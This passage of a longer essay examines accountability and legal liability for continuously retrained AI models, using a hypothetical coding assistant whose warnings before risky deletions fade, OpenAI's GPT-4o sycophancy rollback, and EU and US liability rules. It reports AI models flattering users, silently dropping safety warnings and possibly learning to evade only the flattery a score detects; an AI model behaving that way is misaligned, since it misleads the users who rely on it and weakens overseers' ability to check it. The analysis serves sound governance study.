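To see what the second rule would achieve, suppose the assistant deletes a security check about 100 times a day. At launch it gives a warning in 98% of cases, and six weeks later in only 2%. If the odds of a warning fall at a steady pace, they halve about every four days, and the warning rate is 93% after one week, 79% after two and 50% after three. The rule would trigger after about ten days, when users would have accepted about 55 deletions without a warning, compared with about 2,100 over the full six weeks. False alarms would be rare, because chance alone typically moves the daily rate by only 1.4 points.

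The threshold for warnings should stay where the owner set it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, observe that fixed thresholds often work badly where conditions keep changing, so engineers use thresholds that adjust to recent variation. These suit measures such as requests per hour, but they would be dangerous for warnings because a threshold that follows last week's average would keep falling during a slow decline.

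### Why a rollback may not hold

A rollback changes how the model behaves from then on, but it doesn't undo earlier harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but some people may already have acted on encouragement from the withdrawn one. If the coding assistant's owner rolls back after six weeks, the 2,100 deletions made without a warning are still in customers' software. She needs to know which customers accepted them so that the company can tell those customers what to check.

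A fault carries over from one update to the next, so yesterday's version may have it too. The owner has to restore a version from before the fault and lose any later improvements. She also has to keep user feedback on the faulty versions out of later training. A thumbs-up for flattery stays in the records after the flattering model is withdrawn, and an engineer who reuses those records may train a later model to flatter too. If anyone adopted a new reference model while the fault was present, she must replace that as well.

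Users also get used to a model's manner and may give its replacement poor ratings for lacking it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. This was not the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but the reaction suggests how strongly ratings could push retraining back towards familiar behaviour.

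Most importantly, retraining with the same reward may produce the same behaviour again. If the owner restores the launch version but leaves the penalty for dismissed messages in place, warnings will start to decline again. At the pace assumed above, half would be gone in three weeks. She should not restart the loop until someone has changed the reward and shown, in a trial that does not reach users, that warnings no longer decline.

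A quick patch to the system prompt, like OpenAI's on the Sunday night, is a sensible first step, provided the developer also pauses the retraining loop. Otherwise the next update will train the model on conversations that the patch has altered. The model's behaviour may then come to depend on the patch and could change again when somebody removes it.

### Finding the cause

Changing the right part of the reward requires knowing what went wrong, and that depends on what the company recorded before the incident.

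| Record | What it helps the owner find out |
|---|---|
| Training data, including whatever the pipeline discarded | Whose reactions taught the behaviour |
| The reward code, with the date of each change | What the loop was encouraging at the time |
| The weights of every version, and which users had it when | When the behaviour began and whom it affected |
| Gate results, with the test prompts | Whether the tests missed the fault or someone ignored it |
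| Approvals, refusals and overrides, with names and reasons | Who decided, and what they knew |
| System prompts | Whether retraining was the cause at all |

The company can afford to keep every version. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so 1,750 versions come to 350 terabytes a year. Training data are harder to keep, because they contain users' code and conversations, which the company may have promised to delete. It could keep the full data for a few months, and after that only a description of their sources and the filters applied. The owner should know when the full data will be deleted, since an investigation that starts later will have only the description.

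With the old versions available, she can find when a sudden fault appeared by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, until she reaches the first bad update. At one update every five hours, six weeks produce about 200 updates, so eight tests are enough. This method works much less well for a gradual decline, which no single update caused. In that case she should plot the warning rate over time and look for what changed shortly before it began to fall.

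That gives her possible causes to test, which in the invented company are the reward designer's penalty and the data lead's exclusion of business customers. To test one, engineers can go back to a version from before the decline and retrain it without the suspected cause. Four training runs might end with these warning rates.

| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Without business customers | 2% | 97% |
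| With business customers | 70% | 98% |

Removing the penalty restores almost all the warnings, and including business customers restores most of them. The penalty or the exclusion alone would have done much less damage. The results also show that the data lead's decision contributed to the leak.

OpenAI tested its changes separately by adding them one at a time to a healthy model. This method cannot detect a harm that needs two changes together, but removing changes from the faulty combination can. Google did this in a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and references to hacking stayed roughly constant. Google could therefore attribute the decline in those references to the pressure on the reasoning with some confidence.

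Testing every combination of ten suspects, each either present or absent, would take 1,024 runs, so engineers first have to use the records to narrow the list. A rerun also can't reproduce how users would have behaved without the penalty, because the stored reactions came from people using a model that the penalty had already changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that presenting the training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Engineers should therefore repeat each run several times before they trust a difference between two of them.

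### What experts cannot explain

Even a successful experiment may leave much unexplained. The philosopher Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, its current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. The system then updates and gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The newer version is not necessarily better, and the doctor cannot tell which diagnosis to believe.

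Ordinary methods of explaining AI do not solve this, because they explain one version at a time. A highlighted area on a scan may suggest why today's model detects a tumour, but not why last week's model detected none. An explanation could in principle compare the two versions directly, but Hatherley expects it to be only approximate, which might reassure people without being true.

Update opacity can also make a system more dangerous for people who know it well. They learn from experience when to rely on it, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which people and a model together performed worse after the model changed, until the people had adjusted. A programmer who has used the coding assistant for months has learned that it warns her before doing anything risky. If an update stops those warnings, she assumes a risky edit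 is safe, whereas a new user might have checked it.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds without explaining themselves. Hatherley replies that people can answer questions about why they changed, that small changes in what they know rarely alter their judgement as drastically as an update can alter a model's, and that each person affects fewer decisions than a model does. The first reply is weaker now that a chatbot will readily answer such a question. But its answer is poor evidence of why it changed, because the new weights produce the answer and the model has no memory of having been the old version.

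Ferrario and Hatherley, who develop the idea of update opacity, hold that a person can "say why" an updated model behaves differently without giving a complete causal account. The person only needs to understand the main basis of the difference well enough to communicate it and act on it. A stricter standard would make the owner's duty to explain almost impossible to fulfil. The coding assistant's owner could meet this one by telling the customer that the company had penalised messages users dismissed, that these included warnings, and that the warnings returned when engineers retrained the model without the penalty. She could not say how the weights encode a warning, but the customer doesn't need to know that.

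They also describe three ways in which an explanation can fail. The company may never have recorded the relevant information, or may have recorded it where the person who needs it cannot get it in time. Or that person may have the information but find it too technical or too long to use. An owner can prevent the first failure by keeping good records, but the other two depend on what she tells users.

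Hatherley suggests "update cards" that summarise what changed, but thinks they would be impractical for a system that updates every other day, let alone every five hours. He also discusses a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the old version solves 900 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 920, but fails 45 that the old one solved. Its compatibility is 855 ÷ 900, or 95%. The new version is better overall, but users have no reason to expect its errors on those 45 tasks. An owner could set a minimum score for the release gate, although the score is only as reliable as the list of tasks.

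Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users when the total change since deployment passes a threshold, even if the system is still within its approved limits. The simplest version of the rule adds up the changes in each measure. Suppose the assistant gives warnings 1.5 percentage points less often, edits code in 2.5 points more of its responses and scores 0.4 points lower on the coding test. Each change is within its limit, but together they come to 4.4 points, so a company with a threshold of 4 would tell its users. The simple sum counts a lost warning the same as an extra edit, so the owner would have to give warnings more weight. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no single correct way to choose the measures or thresholds, and they leave the question of whether such notices help to future work.

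Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is a system that helps hospitals decide where to send stroke patients. An update within the approved limits changes its advice for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this keeps under observation a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The manufacturer can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley would put a short notice on the screen where doctors make the decision and record that the hospital had acknowledged it. If the manufacturer decided that an update needed no notice, it would answer for that decision.

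This would make it much clearer who knew what. It could also create a new moral crumple zone, because a doctor with minutes to act may dismiss a notice and then appear on record as having accepted a risk she had no time to consider. The manufacturer should therefore remain answerable for whether the notice was short and clear enough to use, and the hospital for whether the doctor had time to read it.

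### Who could answer for the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's published account meets Ferrario and Hatherley's standard fairly well. In it, OpenAI identifies a likely cause, describes how the review missed it and admits that the launch was "the wrong call". But the company uses "we" throughout and names neither a person nor a post. Leaving out junior staff is consistent with a just culture, but it is harder to defend leaving out the post responsible for the decision, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI had the authority, evidence, time and prior agreement that make it fair to hold an owner to account.

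According to the account, whoever approved the launch had the authority to delay it and knew of the testers' unease, so that person could fairly answer for going ahead. The lack of a test for sycophancy is a partial excuse at best, because the company already knew of the risk and, by Thompson's standard, foreseeing the kind of mistake is enough.

The testers could answer for describing what they saw and for why none of them explicitly raised flattery, but not fairly for the launch, which they evidently had no power to stop. The engineers who added the thumbs signal could explain what it rewarded. Someone should also have been answerable for the combined reward, as distinct from its parts, but it is unclear from the account whether anyone was. The invented company had the same gap between its data lead and its reward designer. Whoever decided which evaluations could block a launch was responsible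 for the missing test, particularly as researchers at the testers' company were already working on related problems.

OpenAI's promises address several of these failures. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it trains on feedback. These changes would give the person approving a launch better evidence and firmer grounds for refusing, but they do not include naming that person. They would also be hard to apply to a loop that releases every five hours.

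There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, the main model's sycophancy score was a little over a third of the latest GPT-4o's. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This addresses the problem directly, but it makes a good result on a similar score less informative, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. The experts who try each model by hand therefore still matter.

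Investigators have since asked for more than OpenAI chose to publish. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention. If nobody recorded who approved an update, why, and what the testers had told them, the company's staff will have to reconstruct the decision from memory more than a year later.

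## Who is legally liable for a model that keeps changing

A customer harmed by an update will usually sue the company that supplied the model, not the employee who owns its retraining loop, and regulators mostly fine companies too. That employee's work still affects the outcome, because the company can defend itself only if it kept records and ran checks. The most detailed rules for a product that changes after sale come from the European Union, where a new law on defective products takes effect on 9 December 2026.

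### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products however careful they were. Europe has applied this rule, called strict liability, to ordinary goods since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new Directive defines software as a product and treats a company that develops it or sells it under its own name as the manufacturer. The company's terms of service cannot limit what it owes an injured person.

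The leak from the hypothetical coding assistant would mostly fall outside these rules. Only individuals can claim, and the customer is a business. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for work, and data that they use for work even if they also use it privately. A leak neither destroys nor corrupts records. Financial loss alone is not enough, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes when discussing companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. The business would have to rely on its contract, and the people named in the records would have to rely on data protection law.

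But if the same assistant deletes a hobbyist's only copy of his family photographs without warning, he can claim under the Directive. He must prove that the assistant was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but he doesn't have to find out who designed the reward or whether that person was careless.

### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Recital 32, in the preamble, states more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. This resembles the argument that starting the retraining loop was itself wrong, but the manufacturer can be liable without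 being to blame.

The hobbyist could not win merely by showing that last month's version was better, because under Article 7 that cannot be the sole reason for finding a defect. But months of reliable warnings would be good evidence of what users were entitled to expect.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11 removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, and under Article 4 the mere ability to supply updates counts as control. A company running a retraining loop always has that ability, so proving that the assistant was safe at launch is no defence. The company also loses the defence when the defect comes from a missing safety update, so an owner who pauses the loop while a dangerous version is in use has to replace that version as well.

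A company can still avoid liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough. This defence still applies to updates, because Article 11(2) removes only the defence about defects that arose later, although the law blog Product Law Perspective describes both as lost. Before 2025, a company might have used it if training on insecure code had made its model malicious in other tasks. The defence would have little chance with the missing warnings, since comparing the assistant with its reference model for a few hours would probably have revealed them. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so companies there would pay even for defects that nobody could have found.

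Other people's misconduct does not reduce what the company owes. If malicious users submitted ratings that taught the assistant to delete files, the company would still owe the hobbyist the full amount. It might owe less if he was at fault himself, perhaps because he approved a deletion without reading it.

### What the company has to disclose

Once the hobbyist presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, Article 9 lets him obtain relevant evidence from the company. This could include the reward formula, the gate's results and the list of tests that engineers overrode. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate, but it can order the company to present the material in an understandable form. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

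Article 10 contains a presumption that suits retrained models particularly well. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would have excessive difficulty proving them, for example because of technical complexity. Update opacity therefore helps the hobbyist, because the company cannot benefit from its own experts' inability to explain why the new version behaves differently. The company may rebut the presumption, but it needs good records to do so.

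The weakness of the disclosure duty is that it covers only evidence the company has. If the company routinely deletes old model versions and logs after a month, a claimant who asks for them in the third month can obtain very little and has to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

The owner's notes may help the claimant. If she wrote in May that warnings were disappearing, and an executive restarted the loop in June, her note is evidence of the defect. Reed Smith warns that in many member states even communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged. Companies therefore have a reason to discourage such notes. Strict liability weakens that reason, because the company owes the hobbyist compensation whether or not anyone knew about the defect. A written warning is much more damaging where the claimant has to prove fault.

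### When a model reached the market

The Directive applies to products "placed on the market" after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only products released before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product released that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

Placing a product on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. That date is easy to identify for a kettle, but harder for software that keeps changing. Suppose the coding assistant went on sale in March 2026 and an update in January 2027 deletes the photographs. If the assistant is one continuing product, it reached the market in March 2026 and the old rules apply. If every update is a new product, the new rules apply from the first update after the deadline, which arrives within the first five hours of 9 December.

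The Directive's concept of substantial modification falls between these two positions. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk. Under Recital 40, a product that an update or continuous learning has substantially modified counts as made available when the modification actually happens. A slightly friendlier tone would not qualify as substantial, but the loss of warnings seems to, since nobody foresaw it and it made deletions more dangerous.

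It is still hard to say when the modification happened. The warning rate fell from 98% to 2% over about 200 updates, none of which changed much. One expert could choose the day it fell below 90%, in the second week, and another the day it reached 50%, at the end of the third. According to Product Law Perspective, a later "substantial modification or update" can bring an older product under the new rules. This is doubtful for an ordinary update, because Article 2 has no such provision.

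The launch date matters less than this suggests. While a company still controls a product, courts do not have to judge its safety as of the launch, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that the defect arose later. The date still matters for products launched before the deadline and for the time limit, since the right to compensation generally expires ten years after a product reaches the market. If the assistant is one product launched in January 2027, and an update destroys somebody's files in March 2037, the right expired two months before the damage. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. An owner's record of every material change and every new reference model gives the court possible start dates for that period.

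The new rules also depend on national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on the 27th. By 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill before parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private company. In early 2027, a hobbyist in Munich may therefore have a stronger claim than one in Vienna.

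### Several firms behind one model

The invented company does everything itself, but real models often have several makers. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Cursor trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model to produce those attempts. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection after users noticed it. An injured customer might not know that Moonshot and Fireworks were involved.

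If Composer harmed a consumer in the EU, Cursor would be the manufacturer under the Directive. Moonshot could be liable as the maker of a component, but only if Kimi itself was defective and made Composer defective too. If Cursor's retraining had removed a safe behaviour that Kimi had, Moonshot would have a good defence. Moonshot might not be able to rely on the exemption for free and open-source software, which covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It has described Cursor's use of Kimi, through Fireworks, as an authorised commercial partnership.

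Fireworks is harder to classify, although an error in its work could damage the model. Kimi sends each token through only a few of its many "experts", or subnetworks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Fireworks' software and Cursor's could choose different experts for the same token, which would put errors into the training calculation. Cursor therefore has Fireworks' software return its choices and reuses them in training. If this safeguard failed and made Composer unsafe, Fireworks might have contributed to the harm without having made a component. It could still be liable as the provider of a "related service" if the finished product needed its servers to work. Otherwise, Cursor would have to try to recover its losses under its contract with Fireworks.

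When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the one that pays can pursue the others. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. But software that people download directly from an American company may have neither, in which case the claimant may have to enforce a judgment abroad.

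### When retraining makes a company the provider

The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a general-purpose model answerable to regulators. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The European Commission began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, alongside national authorities (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

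Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties are limited to what it changed.

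Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computing as Kimi's, or about nine times the guideline's threshold of one third. Cursor was probably the provider of Composer 2, if a model specialised in code still counts as general-purpose.

Small updates are a harder case. Suppose the invented company licenses its base model, and each update uses 0.01% of the computing that went into the original. Each update is far below the one-third threshold, but together they pass it after about 3,330 updates, or 23 months at the five-hour pace. The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and do not make clear whether a series of updates should be added together. Adding them makes more sense, since a company could otherwise avoid the duties by splitting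 one training run into many short ones.

Even then, the amount of computing power used for retraining is a poor guide to danger. The warnings disappeared within six weeks, after about 200 updates. By then, the company would have used 2% as much computing power as the original training, far too little to make it the model's provider under the guideline.

### The insurance agent

It is hard to apply any of these rules to Wilf-Townsend's example of an insurance agent whose daily work gradually teaches a tool to discriminate by race. Discrimination is not a form of damage under the Product Liability Directive, so a rejected client would have to rely on discrimination law, which usually places liability first on the insurer that made the decision.

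Read literally, the AI Act could give an insurance agent the duties of a software developer because a tool learned from her ordinary work. Tools that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance are high-risk systems, and under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Changes the provider fixed in advance do not count, but discrimination the tool learns later would not be among them. A better reading is that the software firm made the modification, because it designed the tool to learn from the agent. Article 15 supports this reading by requiring providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones.

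Wilf-Townsend argues that the problem arises because continual learning separates knowledge of a model from control over it. He considers placing liability on the firm that adapted the tool for insurers, and suggests that regulators might restrict how developers let models change. Here, both ideas would make that firm responsible, since only it could have limited how much one agent's data could change the tool. The insurer should still answer to the client, because it can compare its decisions across racial groups without understanding the model's weights.

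In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims about discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. The Act lets regulators fine a provider, but it does not give the rejected client compensation.

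### Claims in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Under this law, the invented company could not defend itself by saying that the model learned to drop the warnings by itself.

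But AB 316 does not create strict liability. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or shares the fault with someone else. If the insurance case arose in California, the developer, the software firm and the agent would all lose the same excuse and then argue about their shares of the fault.

Lawsuits over chatbots have tested whether AI software can be a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

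The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. Seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and argued that he had misused ChatGPT, a defence that AB 316 would leave open. The parents also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees they could not yet identify. A document naming the owner of a retraining loop would make that person easy to identify.

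Regulators are also seeking answers from individuals. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Such a demand is not an accusation, but the FTC can sue individuals who took part in a deceptive or unfair practice or had the authority to control it. To recover money from them, it generally has to show that they knew about the practice. An accountable owner has the authority to control such practices by design, so before accepting the role she should find out whether the company will pay for her legal defence.

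### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an October 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician installing new code on eight servers had missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and the missed server still contained that function. The server did not register when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending orders to the market and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

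Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had designed them as alarms and staff did not usually read them. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers like Knight must have controls that stop erroneous orders, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and that its 2012 certificate did not state that they complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order did not penalise the technician, the chief executive or any other individual.

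The certificate works like approved limits in that the chief executive answers for the controls rather than for each trade. It failed at Knight partly because someone could sign it without showing that the controls worked. A certificate for a retraining loop would be more useful if it required the owner to state when she last stopped the loop and restored an earlier version, and how long that took.

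The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so fear of the SEC can hardly have been its main reason to be careful. But Knight's software mostly harmed Knight, whereas a company whose coding assistant deletes other people's files may lose almost nothing unless the law makes it pay.

### Whether the firm or the person should pay

Strict liability compensates the hobbyist even when nobody deserves blame. It also gives a company a reason to consider how often it releases updates as well as how carefully. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about risky activities in general in 1980. Suppose releasing every five hours instead of every week earns a company an extra €1 million a year but causes €3 million of extra harm, even with every reasonable precaution. If the company pays only when it is at fault, it owes nothing and keeps the faster schedule. Under strict liability,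 the faster schedule costs it €2 million overall, so it chooses the weekly one.

The calculation assumes that injured people claim compensation. If only one in ten does, the company pays €300,000 and the faster schedule is profitable again. A firm with €50 million also cannot pay for €500 million of harm. The European rules leave out some of the most likely harms from a retraining loop, such as leaked business records and discrimination. A product manager whose bonus depends on this month's growth may have left long before any claim arrives.

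Penalties on individuals can reach that manager and deter acts that might prevent a claim, such as deleting the logs. They work less well if the employer or an insurer pays the fine, and they can punish people for bad luck. A careful owner with a 2% chance of a serious incident each year has an 18% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.98^10). If every incident brought a personal fine, sensible people would refuse the role or hide their mistakes. Britain's senior managers regime reduces this problem by judging whether managers took reasonable steps.

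The law can also make a company assign responsibility for risks without making the people it names pay. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe in their safety frameworks who oversees, owns, monitors and checks severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist. If a company breaches the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the company, rather than those people, pays the fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

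It makes most sense for the company to pay for the damage, and for individuals to be penalised only for what they knowingly did. The company in the example would then compensate the hobbyist for his photographs. The reward designer, who forgot that warnings are messages, would face no legal penalty, and neither would the owner if she had stopped the loop and reported the danger. An executive who read her report and restarted the loop anyway could be fined or barred from holding a similar position, even if no one lost a file.
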